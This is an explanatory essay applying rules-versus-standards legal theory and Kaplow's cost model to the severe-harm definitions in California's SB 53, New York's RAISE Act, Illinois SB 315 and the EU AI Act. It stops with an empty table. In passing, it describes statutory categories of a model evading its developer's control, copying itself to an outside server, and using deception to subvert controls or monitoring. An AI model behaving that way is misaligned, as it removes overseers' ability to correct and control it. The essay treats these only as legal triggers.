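# Rules or standards: how precisely should the law define severe AI harm?

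## What are rules and standards, and what does a severity definition do?

Legal theorists divide legal commands into rules and standards. Lawmakers largely settle the content of a rule before people act, leaving mostly questions of fact to whoever applies it. A standard gets most of its content after people have acted, from the court or official who decides the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis by Louis Kaplow, gives the example of speed limits on an expressway. A legislature can forbid driving above 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, or driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard.

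Lawmakers now face the choice between rules and standards in regulating artificial intelligence. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all placed special duties on companies that build the most capable AI models, and each had to decide how severe a harm must be before those duties apply. The three states specified a number of casualties and a sum of money. The EU used open-ended terms, such as a "significant impact" on its market.

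A traffic court applying the 55-mile limit only has to find out how fast the car was going. A court applying the ban on excessive speed must also decide whether that speed was excessive given the road, the weather and the traffic. Someone doing 60 on an empty road on a clear morning breaks the numerical limit but may well satisfy the ban on excessive speed. Lawyers call a law overinclusive when it covers cases like this, which its purpose would leave out. They call it underinclusive when it misses cases that its purpose would cover, such as a driver who keeps to the limit by doing 50 in thick fog but may still be driving far too fast.

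The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. A ban on excessive speed has some content from the day it is enacted, because it is obvious that 15 miles per hour is not excessive and that 130 is. It gains more as courts decide cases. Once an appeal court has held that 70 in heavy rain is excessive, later drivers know this, and that part of the standard has become something close to a rule. Even with a numerical speed limit, a court may still have to decide whether the limit binds a motorist who is rushing a dying passenger to hospital. Kaplow focuses on how much of a law's content is settled in advance and how much is settled later. The timing matters to him mainly because rules tend to cost more to make, while standards tend to cost more to follow and apply.

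This test applies in the same way whoever supplies the content. An agency that publishes a regulation before anyone sets out on the road has moved the law toward a rule, just as the legislature would have done. Kaplow insists that a law's level of detail is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A schedule of speed limits that vary with the weather, the vehicle and the hour is a complex rule, while a ban on excessive speed under which the court may consider only the traffic is a simple standard. AI statutes tend to have long definitions, but length alone does not settle anything in advance. Standards in this sense are also unrelated to the technical standards that engineering bodies publish, although AI laws refer to those too.

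### Severity and scope

A severity definition is the part of a law that sets how serious an AI harm, or the risk of one, must be for the law's duties or powers to apply. A figure in that definition, such as 50 people or $1 billion, is a numeric threshold. The same laws also contain scope thresholds, which are large figures unrelated to harm that determine which models or companies the law covers.

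California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) uses two numerical thresholds. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

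A company above both thresholds owes the duties of a large frontier developer even if its models never hurt anyone, while a small firm whose model took less computing power to train falls outside the law's main chapter, even if that model could help someone kill thousands. The legislature acknowledged in a finding at the start of the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

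Scope is also much easier to establish than severity. A developer can read its computing use off its logs and its revenue off its accounts, whereas it would have to forecast the chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's scope definitions, but not its severity definition. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must aim for simple tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify.

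### "Catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53's severity definition is its definition of "catastrophic risk". It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total. All of the harm must arise from a single incident, so two hundred unrelated thefts of $10 million each would not qualify, although they total $2 billion.

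Size alone does not suffice. AGORA's text limits the definition to incidents in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
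- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model gives hospitals the wrong dose for a drug, doctors follow the advice, and 60 patients die. The death toll is above the threshold, but the event fits none of the three descriptions, so the risk of it is not a catastrophic risk.

The statute then excludes some risks. It does not count risks from information that a model outputs if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute. A separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. A cyberattack that reduced the value of a company's shares by $5 billion would therefore not reach the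 financial threshold through that loss, though "property" does include intangible property. Several of the words around the numbers, including "material" and "meaningful", are as open to interpretation as "excessive".

Two other states have adopted the definition almost word for word, New York in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The scope thresholds are also the same. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states and sees the shared template as a de facto national standard.

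California uses the definition twice. The state's whistleblower protections, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, repeat it with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The employer must still be a frontier developer, but the risk may come from a model that took less than 10^26 operations to train. This version covers more models but keeps the same harm thresholds, so it clearly separates severity from scope.

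California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

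### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without specifying a number of victims or a sum of money. Under Article 3(65), it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products and services that other firms build on it.

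Point 2 of the same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A judgment of systemic risk therefore depends on both, but the Act sets no rule for weighing one against the other. A regulator has to decide whether a remote chance of a very large accident matters more than the near certainty of a modest one.

Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives examples that include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Much of this has no counterpart in the American definition, where a subverted election would count only if it came with casualties or property damage. The examples show which sorts of harm the lawmakers had in mind, but not how much of any of them is enough. Samuel Carey,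 in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), argues that the Act institutionalizes uncertainty instead of resolving it and turns systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category. This fairly describes how a standard looks to someone who has to comply with it.

The Act's first major revision did not change this wording. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 3 in July 2026, but the amendments concern the term "safety component" and add two definitions of smaller companies. The Act itself entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2, 2025.

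The term "systemic risk" can be confusing because the Act also uses it in the name of a category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which concerns scope. A model can enter this category by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, as Leïla Sayssa explains in *Systemic risk* (2025). A company whose model is in the category has duties, and the definition in point 65 determines which risks those duties concern.

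### Planning, reporting and blocking

Lawmakers can use a severity definition to specify which risks a developer must plan for and what it must report, and to limit when government may block a model.

At present, the definition of "catastrophic risk" mainly affects planning. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which documents its protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using one extensively in-house. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default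 every three months. The severity definition limits which risks all these documents must cover, so a company would not be in breach merely by ignoring a risk of 30 deaths in its framework, however likely the deaths were.

The duty on European providers is less definite. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk and, according to the text on activeMind.legal, to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. It is unclear whether that duty covers a risk of 30 deaths.

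Reporting duties depend only partly on the severity definition. Under SB 53, any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify in all three states, and only two of them depend on the severity definition. One is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The other is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The remaining two are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and loss of control of a model, which qualify if they cause even one bodily injury.

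The EU likewise sets a lower bar for reports than for plans. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Act's general definition of that term, in point 49 of Article 3, includes the death of one person. It also includes serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A law may therefore contain several severity definitions with different thresholds, and a criticism of the 50-person line as a trigger for planning does not necessarily apply to reporting.

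SB 53 does not let California block a model because of catastrophic risk, which would be a much graver step than demanding a document. The law's sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would use almost the same numbers as SB 53 to decide when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if a risk was both foreseeable and imminent and threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damages above $1 billion. The risk would have to stem from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

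The draft bill uses familiar figures but applies a stricter test. California's definition covers a risk that is foreseeable and material, while the draft bill also requires the risk to be imminent. Of the four classes of weapon in the state laws, it keeps only biological weapons. It also uses the figures for a different purpose. In a planning duty they mark where the company's obligations begin, but in the draft bill they mark where the government's power begins, so a company is free to release its model if the risk falls below them.

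The EU has given its officials more discretion. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request mitigation measures from a provider after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The clause on restriction and recall doesn't mention systemic risk, so it rests on the article's opening condition that the request be "necessary and appropriate", which is a broader standard.

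## Is "more than 50 people or $1 billion" really a rule?

The two figures in California's definition of catastrophic risk are about as exact as legal language gets. The threshold for deaths is more than 50, so 51 is enough. But a developer has to apply the whole definition, so whether it works as a rule also depends on the other phrases, and on how much of their meaning anyone can know before a company trains or releases a model.

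### The definition phrase by phrase

SB 53's glossary, which AGORA reproduces, defines "property", "deploy" and "model weight", among other terms, but not "material", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level", "meaningful" or "cyberattack". The table below separates the parts of the definition that a reader can know in advance from those that somebody will have to decide later.

| Phrase | Settled in advance | Left for later |
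|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Risks that nobody could have anticipated are out | How likely the harm must be, over what period, and who must have been able to foresee it |
| "materially contribute" | A model that played no part in the harm is out | How large a part is enough when people and other tools also played one |
| "death of, or serious injury to" | Death counts | How bad an injury must be, and whether it must be physical |
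| "more than 50 people" | The number | Nothing, apart from which injuries go into the count |
| More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | The sum, and that intangible property counts | How to value stolen data, and whether lost business is a loss of property |
| "single incident" | Unrelated events do not add up | Whether linked events, weeks or countries apart, are one incident |
| "expert-level assistance" | The four classes of weapon | Which experts set the level, and whether to judge the model's answer or what the user could do with it |
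| "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A model acting with nobody watching qualifies | How attentive the human must be |
| A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Criminal law supplies the four crimes | What a cyberattack is, and how to treat crimes that require intent |
| "Evading the control" of developer or user | A model that copies itself to an outside server qualifies | Whether working around a minor restriction is enough |
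| Exclusion of publicly accessible information | Text that anyone can find on an open website is out | What is "substantially similar" |
| Exclusion of lawful federal activity | Activity with clear legal authority is out | Disputes about whether an activity was lawful |
| Exclusion of harm in combination with other software | Very little | The meaning of "materially contribute", again |

The most important thing the definition leaves out is how likely the harm must be. A model with a 1-in-10 chance of contributing to 60 deaths has an expected toll of six deaths, while a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of one. Both disasters would exceed the threshold, but a developer can't tell from the statute whether either risk is "material". The definition also sets no time period, even though a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year grows to about 1 in 100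 over ten years. Two careful teams could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

Some of the open phrases also determine which harms count toward the thresholds. An unsupervised model might break into 400 companies over six weeks through the same software flaw and destroy $3 million worth of data at each. If the whole campaign is a single incident, the loss is $1.2 billion, which exceeds the threshold. The largest loss is only $3 million if each break-in is a separate incident. The precise $1 billion figure doesn't settle which reading of "single incident" is correct.

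"Serious injury" raises a similar problem. SB 53 uses three expressions for injury. Two of the events that developers must report involve "bodily injury", and developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". The definition of catastrophic risk uses only "serious injury". A lawyer could argue that the legislature left out "physical" on purpose, so that severe psychological harm counts toward the 50, but the omission could also be loose drafting.

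A court would still have to use judgment in applying the list of crimes, although the list seems the most settled part of the definition because it borrows meanings that courts have worked out over centuries. The test is whether the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had committed it. Murder and theft require a state of mind as well as an act, so the court would have to decide what intentions to attribute to the hypothetical human.

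The exclusion for public information could matter even more. A model might combine steps from 200 published papers into one working protocol for making a pathogen, even though the protocol itself isn't public. The exclusion covers much of what people fear about AI and biological weapons if "substantially similar" refers to the steps, but much less if it refers to the protocol.

The numbers let a developer set aside any risk whose worst plausible outcome is a dozen injuries and a few million dollars in damage, without deciding what "material" means. The thresholds are more useful for ruling risks out than for ruling them in. They are also easier to apply after a disaster, when investigators can count the dead, than before one, when a company writing its safety framework has to forecast the count. That forecast will depend on assumptions about who might misuse the model and how well they would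 succeed.

SB 53 leaves part of this work to the companies, whose frameworks set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Some of the law's content is therefore set in advance, but each developer sets its own, and competitors may choose different thresholds.

Kevin Clermont, a scholar of civil procedure, finds the usual line between rules and standards too vague. In *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020), he proposes a distinction between binary and scalar directives. A binary directive is a checklist of yes/no conditions, while a scalar directive calls for judgments of degree. SB 53 has the form of a checklist. Every condition must hold, and exceeding one cannot make up for falling short on another, so a near-certain risk of 45 deaths with little property damage falls outside the definition. The EU's "systemic risk", which combines probability with severity, is scalar.

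Conditions that look binary do not always stay binary. Clermont's running example is the court order that stops someone from acting while a lawsuit is pending. The most urgent form, the temporary restraining order, supposedly depended on a yes/no condition, "irreparable harm", but in practice courts came to apply the looser test they use for longer-lasting orders. "Material risk" could easily loosen in the same way. It is hard to judge whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is material without considering how many people would die, and a court that considers this is weighing probability against severity, much as an EU official would.

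### Vague words with settled meanings

So far this analysis has relied on the words of the statute, and Kaplow would object that wording is an unreliable guide. He looks instead at how much of a law's content somebody has already worked out. In a footnote to *Rules Versus Standards*, quoted in Covey's *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (2016), Kaplow calls a law "rule-like" if it in fact makes cases easier to resolve and outcomes easier to predict, so he would count a vague phrase as a rule if everyone knows what it means.

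In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver warns against judging the clarity of a text from its words alone. His extreme example is a regulation that bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" from piloting a commercial airplane. If pilots and regulators all understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the regulation would be exactly as clear as a retirement age, despite its vague wording. Diver concedes that this shared understanding is implausible for pilots.

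"Systemic risk" could acquire a settled meaning in the same way, without any amendment to the EU AI Act. If the European Commission announced that it would treat every realistic risk of more than 100 deaths as systemic, and then did so consistently, providers would soon plan around that number as if it were in the Act. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already makes the term somewhat more definite by naming particular risks that its signatories must assess. Such guidance is less secure than legislation, because officials can revise it and a court can disagree with it.

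Courts can also fill in a standard through precedent, but a higher court may forbid it. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several areas of law in which the US Supreme Court has forbidden lower courts to develop subsidiary rules for applying its standards and insisted that they apply the standards in their original, open form. A term may therefore stay vague for decades because a higher court wants it to.

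The meaning of open-ended terms in California's SB 53, such as "material", will probably stay unsettled for some time. Courts settle such questions by deciding lawsuits, and only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations on which federal reporting rules a developer may follow in place of the state's, but that power does not cover the meaning of "material".

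A definition can also be worded exactly while much of its content remains unsettled. If the legislature had replaced "material" with "at least a 1-in-10,000 chance per year", the definition would have looked much more like a rule, but there is no agreed method for calculating the chance that a model will help somebody release a pathogen. One team might estimate 1 in 2,000 and another 1 in 200,000, and a court would have to choose between their methods. The number would narrow the argument, since everyone would know what they were trying to estimate, but the court would still have to settle most of the definition's content after the fact.

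### Precision and complexity

Diver's pilot example also illustrates Kaplow's distinction between a law's level of detail and its form. Diver imagines a policymaker who wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training their replacements. He then drafts the policy in three ways:

- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday.
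- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may pilot a commercial airplane if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, weight, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

The age limit was real. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted it in 1959, and a federal appeals court upheld it the following year.

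Diver judges each draft by three tests. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to an actual situation without too much difficulty or effort. It is congruent if it produces the behavior the policymaker wanted.

The age limit is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may miss some who should stop. The ban on unreasonable risk is short and seems faithful to the purpose, but different people will read it differently. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they are laborious to use. Diver suggests that researchers could measure these qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people the text addresses. Agreement among the respondents would indicate transparency, agreement with the policymaker's answers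 would indicate congruence, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. He considers such measures expensive proxies at best.

Compromises between rules and standards tend to have the same problems. If the policymaker exempts fit pilots over 60, it has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is opaque. The ability to "press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. Listing factors to consider, such as age, alertness and experience, adds little transparency unless the list also weights them.

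A bare count of 50 casualties would have made SB 53's definition transparent, but it would also have covered many accidents that have nothing to do with the dangers peculiar to advanced AI. The drafters narrowed the definition by describing the model's conduct and adding exclusions, which made it more congruent with its apparent purpose. But they wrote these additions largely in open-ended words, so the definition lost some of the transparency that the numbers had provided. It also became less accessible, because a developer now has to work through about a dozen phrases.

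Diver would doubt that the EU definition is more accessible because it is shorter, or more congruent because it nearly restates lawmakers' concerns. Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, or whether an impact on the Union market is "significant", can require as many separate inquiries as the tables contain. The definition's congruence also depends on officials sharing the legislators' idea of significance.

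Since rules and standards can each be simple or complex, a drafter has at least four options. The definitions in this grid are illustrations, and no legislature has enacted them:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A harm is severe if more than 50 people die of it within 30 days. | A harm is severe if it scores more than 100 points. Each death within 30 days scores 2, each hospital stay of more than 72 hours by a survivor scores 1, and each full $20 million in repair costs scores 2. |
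| **Standard** | A harm is severe if the loss of life is unacceptably large. | A harm is severe if it is unacceptably large in view of the number of victims, the gravity and permanence of their injuries, the damage to property, infrastructure and democratic institutions, and the chances of repairing it. |

If an attack on a water system killed 30 people, put 35 others in hospital for a week and cost $60 million to repair, it would not be severe under the simple rule, because only 30 people died. Under the complex rule it would score 60 points for the deaths, 35 for the hospital stays and 6 for the repairs, and the total of 101 would be just enough to make it severe. The complex rule is slower to apply and somebody had to choose its weights, but two honest people with the same records would reach the same total. Under the simple standard, the court may look only at the deaths but would still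 have to decide whether 30 is unacceptable. Under the complex standard, it could consider almost everything and would decide how much weight to give each factor.

All four drafts define a harm that has already happened. A planning duty concerns risk, so to use any of these definitions in one, the drafter would also have to specify how likely the harm must be. SB 53 does this with the 
phrase "foreseeable and material", which is a standard. Applying the planning duty therefore involves a standard even for the casualty count, the most rule-like element of SB 53's definition. That definition as a whole is a complex mixture of rule and standard, so it belongs in neither row of the grid. The EU's definition is a complex standard because it covers health, safety, security, rights and society at large without ranking them.

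### Do the arguments cancel out?

Some scholars doubt that it is worth arguing about which row to choose. The best-known sceptic is Pierre Schlag, whose *Rules and Standards* (1985) opens with a dispute between the judges Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo. Holmes held in 1927 that a driver who cannot be sure whether a train is coming must stop at the railroad crossing and, if necessary, get out and look. Cardozo rejected this as a general requirement in 1934 because getting out can be useless or even dangerous, and preferred to ask whether the driver had shown reasonable caution. Holmes could reply that drivers need to know what the law expects of them, and Cardozo could reply that no formula suits every crossing, but neither reply would refute the other. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, uses the same example to introduce the pros and cons of rules and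 standards.

Schlag objects that the whole debate has this structure, because every virtue of rules has a matching vice, and so does every virtue of standards. In AI law, a defender of numeric thresholds can argue that the 50-person line lets developers plan with confidence. A critic can answer that it also lets them avoid the rule, for instance by adopting assumptions that put the worst case at 45 deaths. A defender of open terms can argue that they let officials act on dangers no legislature foresaw, and a critic can answer that they also let officials find a systemic risk in a company's products because they dislike the company. Schlag's later *Formalism and Realism in Ruins (Mapping the Logics of Collapse)* still lists rules versus standards among the legal disputes whose arguments "remain inconclusive".

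Russell Covey builds on Schlag's work in his study of criminal sentencing and calls the debate over the virtues and vices of rules and standards "circular and indeterminate". He argues that a law can look uniform from one perspective and arbitrary from another. The 50-person threshold treats all risks of 60 deaths alike, which seems fair. But it also puts a risk of 51 deaths in the same class as a risk of 50,000, and a risk of 50 deaths in the same class as no risk at all. Covey adds that rules and standards tend to converge in practice, because precedents make standards more rigid while exceptions and enforcement discretion make rules more flexible.

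Kaplow replies that rules and standards differ plainly in routine cases, even if clever lawyers can make them look alike in hard ones. Most speeding cases don't involve an emergency, such as rushing a dying passenger to hospital, so a court with a numerical speed limit usually has much less to decide than a court without one.

Some of the evidence Covey cites gives Kaplow some support. In the 1980s Congress replaced federal judges' broad discretion over sentences with detailed guidelines, a move from standards toward rules. One study Covey cites found that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent before the guidelines to 11 percent in their early years. The gap would probably not have narrowed like this if legal form made no difference. Other studies he cites found that racial disparities grew after the reform, and some blamed mandatory minimum sentences,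 which are the strictest kind of rule. Legal form therefore seems to have effects, but people who agree about those effects can still disagree about whether the law has become more equal.

Kaplow's reply refutes the claim that the choice between rules and standards makes no difference. It doesn't show that either is better in general, and he doesn't claim that it does. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, similarly thinks that the choice depends on which costs dominate in a particular situation, and that no rule can tell lawmakers which to use.

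The reply is also weaker for severity definitions than for speed limits. Companies will usually apply SB 53's definition before a release, to decide whether a model's new abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, rather than to count deaths afterwards. The number 50 will usually cause little trouble, since a successful biological attack could plainly kill more people than that. The hard question will be whether the risk is material, and a developer in California has barely more guidance on that than one in the EU.

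## When is a rule cheaper than a standard?

Kaplow compares the total costs of rules and standards, from making the law to applying it in court. Lawmakers work out a rule's content once, whereas everyone who needs to know a standard's content has to work it out or predict it. A rule costs more to create but less to use, so it is cheaper overall only if people use it often enough.

Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses chemical waste as an example. A rule would list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would ban the release of "hazardous" substances. To write the rule, the government has to study which substances are dangerous and in what amounts. A standard lets the government skip those studies at first, but then every business with waste to dispose of, and every court that hears a case, has to investigate for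 itself. Thousands of small dry cleaners use the same fluids, so it makes sense to study those fluids once and publish the results. Studying a substance that hardly anyone uses might cost more than it saves.

Before Kaplow, Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) treated the choice between precise and general laws as a way to keep down the costs of the legal system. Kaplow credits them and Diver with several of the points about legal costs and behavior. Ehrlich and Posner were mainly interested in how precise a law should be, whereas Kaplow holds the level of detail constant and asks who should supply that detail and when.

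### Kaplow's model

An appendix to the 1992 article presents this reasoning as a small mathematical model with three stages. First, the government enacts a rule or a standard. Then the people or firms governed by the law, whom economists call actors, decide whether to pay for legal advice and how much care to take. Finally, some of them cause harm, and a court applies the law to what they did.

Each stage has its own cost. Promulgation cost is what lawmakers spend on working out the law's content and enacting it. Advice cost is what an actor spends to learn how the law applies to its plans, including the time of its own lawyers and engineers. Enforcement cost is what courts, agencies and the parties spend on a case. The comparison depends only on the differences between a rule and a standard, so the model needs five quantities:

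- *k* is the extra promulgation cost of a rule.
- *c* is the extra advice cost of a standard, for each actor who takes advice.
- *e* is the extra enforcement cost of a standard, for each case.
- *n* is the number of actors.
- *p* is the probability that an actor causes harm that leads to a case.

Suppose that all the actors take advice, whether the law is a rule or a standard. They all learn what the law requires, so they take the same precautions and cause the same harm under both, and these drop out of the comparison. The standard costs each of the *n* actors an extra *c* in advice, or *nc* in total. On average *np* of them end up in a case, and each case costs an extra *e*, which adds *npe*. The rule adds *k*, once. The rule is therefore more expensive only if

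*k* > *nc* + *npe*

The right-hand side grows with the number of actors, while the left-hand side stays the same. This is the formal version of the argument about dry cleaners.

If nobody takes advice under either a rule or a standard, the term *nc* disappears. The actors guess what the law requires and take the same precautions either way, so the rule saves money only in court, and it is more expensive than a standard if *k* > *npe*. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) restates the model and begins with this situation. He explains that if accidents are few and courts can evaluate them efficiently, the legislature shouldn't bother researching whether the activity is harmful.

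People may also pay for legal advice about a rule but not about a standard, because it costs less to read a list than to predict a court's judgment. The rule then changes what people do as well as what they spend. For example, a dry cleaner might save $400 in wasted precautions and expected liability by knowing the law. If advice costs $100 under a rule and $600 under a standard, the dry cleaner will buy it under the rule and be $300 better off. Under the standard it won't buy the advice, and may take expensive precautions with a harmless fluid or pour a dangerous one down the drain.

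The $300 is less than the $500 difference in the price of advice. The same is true for every actor in the dry cleaner's position, because anyone who stood to gain more than $600 would have paid for advice under the standard too. The rule therefore does not save *c* for an actor who would never have spent it. The rule may also lead to fewer court cases, since better-informed actors may cause less harm.

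Posner points out that some people will learn the law whether it is a rule or a standard, some will learn it only if it is a rule, and some won't learn it at all, so the choice depends on how large each group is and how much it gains.

### What precedent changes

In the model so far, each court decides a question afresh, even if other courts have already answered it. In practice, precedents gradually turn a standard into something closer to a rule. Once a court has held that a certain solvent is hazardous, every dry cleaner can look up the answer.

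This makes standards more attractive, because the extra costs of advice and enforcement stop with the first decision. If no case ever arises, nobody has to pay for a definitive answer. But actors have no guidance until a court decides a case, which can take decades. The main advantage of waiting is that more information may emerge. Kaplow doubts that it often does, since a court learns mostly about the one case in front of it, and he suggests that it may be more efficient to commission a study at the outset.

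Courts might not set a precedent on what counts as severe AI harm until a disaster has happened. They could also interpret the definition in a dispute over paperwork, for instance if California's attorney general sued a company for leaving a risk out of its safety framework. That case would help clarify what "material" means without anyone having died, but only if it was brought and the parties didn't settle before a ruling.

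### Rare disasters and frequent consultations

Under the model, a standard at first seems cheaper than a rule for severe AI harm. Disasters that kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property are rare, so courts will seldom have to decide whether one has occurred. If *p* is tiny, so is *npe*, and spending a lot on a definition that courts will hardly ever use seems wasteful.

But *p* appears only in the enforcement term. The advice term, *nc*, is the same whether disasters are common or unheard of, because companies pay for advice before anyone knows whether harm will follow. Kaplow similarly warns against judging how common an activity is from the number of reported cases. A common activity may lead to few cases because harm is improbable, the authorities seldom detect it, or the parties settle. A rule may also keep cases rare by letting many people comply cheaply.

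In AI law, developers and officials have to apply the definition of severe harm long before a disaster. Either may face a consultation in which they must decide whether something meets the definition. Planning and reporting duties can also raise the question of whether a risk is catastrophic, as can the annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Deciding that a risk is not catastrophic also takes work, and that decision doesn't appear in court reports.

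If *n* counts consultations instead of actors, it can be large even though only a handful of companies train frontier models. This extends Kaplow's model, in which each actor faces the law once. The extension seems natural, since a company that releases six models has to ask about the risks of each. But it could exaggerate the cost of a standard, because the company may be able to reuse the advice it bought for the first model when it releases the second.

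Large developers have legal departments and will probably take advice under any law that carries penalties. An engineer who suspects that a model is dangerous may read California's whistleblower law to see whether it protects a complaint, but is less likely to pay a lawyer. Without one, the engineer could learn something from "more than 50 people", although "material" would remain obscure, and would learn less from a term like "systemic risk". The engineer therefore resembles the dry cleaner, and a clearer definition could change whether a warning reaches the authorities.

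Posner also argues that a standard may be inappropriate even for conduct that is rare and seldom reaches court, because it may cause overcompliance. When people can't tell which acts a court will condemn, they may try to look like the sort of person a court would approve of. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Soviet officials campaigned against motorcycle helmets, which came only from the West, as a sign of disloyalty. No law banned helmets, but riders began to wear them only at night. Posner expects a much milder form of this behavior under ordinary legal standards.

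An AI company might similarly commission impressive-looking evaluations of remote risks because it can't tell what a regulator will consider severe. These evaluations cost money even if nobody brings a case. Posner concedes that overcompliance can be good for society if the extra care prevents enough harm, which may well be true for AI models that could help someone start an epidemic. But evaluations that a company designs mainly to impress a regulator are harder to defend.

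### A worked example

No one has published figures for the cost of interpreting a severity definition, so all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are five large developers. In a typical year, each releases six new or modified models, writes four summaries of the risks from internal use, checks eight incidents against its reporting duties, reviews its safety framework once and undergoes one audit. If each of these tasks requires consulting the definition once, each developer consults it 20 times a year, and all five together consult it 500 times over five years.

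Working out a good rule costs the legislature $5 million (*k*) more than enacting a standard. Under the standard, each consultation costs an extra $30,000 (*c*) in advice. One consultation in a thousand leads to a case (*p* = 0.001), and each case costs an extra $2 million (*e*) under the standard. Because *p* covers cases of any kind, including disputes over missing documents, it can be much higher than the chance of a catastrophe.

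The extra advice costs 500 × $30,000, or $15 million, and the extra enforcement costs 500 × 0.001 × $2 million, or $1 million. The standard therefore adds $16 million and the rule adds $5 million, making the rule $11 million cheaper. Each consultation costs $32,000 more under the standard, so the two forms break even at about 156 consultations.

Spending $5 million on a special rule would be wasteful for an unusual kind of harm that developers consider only 10 times in the five years, because the standard then adds just $320,000 in costs.

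The following table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Extra cost of the standard at 500 consultations | Break-even number of consultations | Cheaper at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
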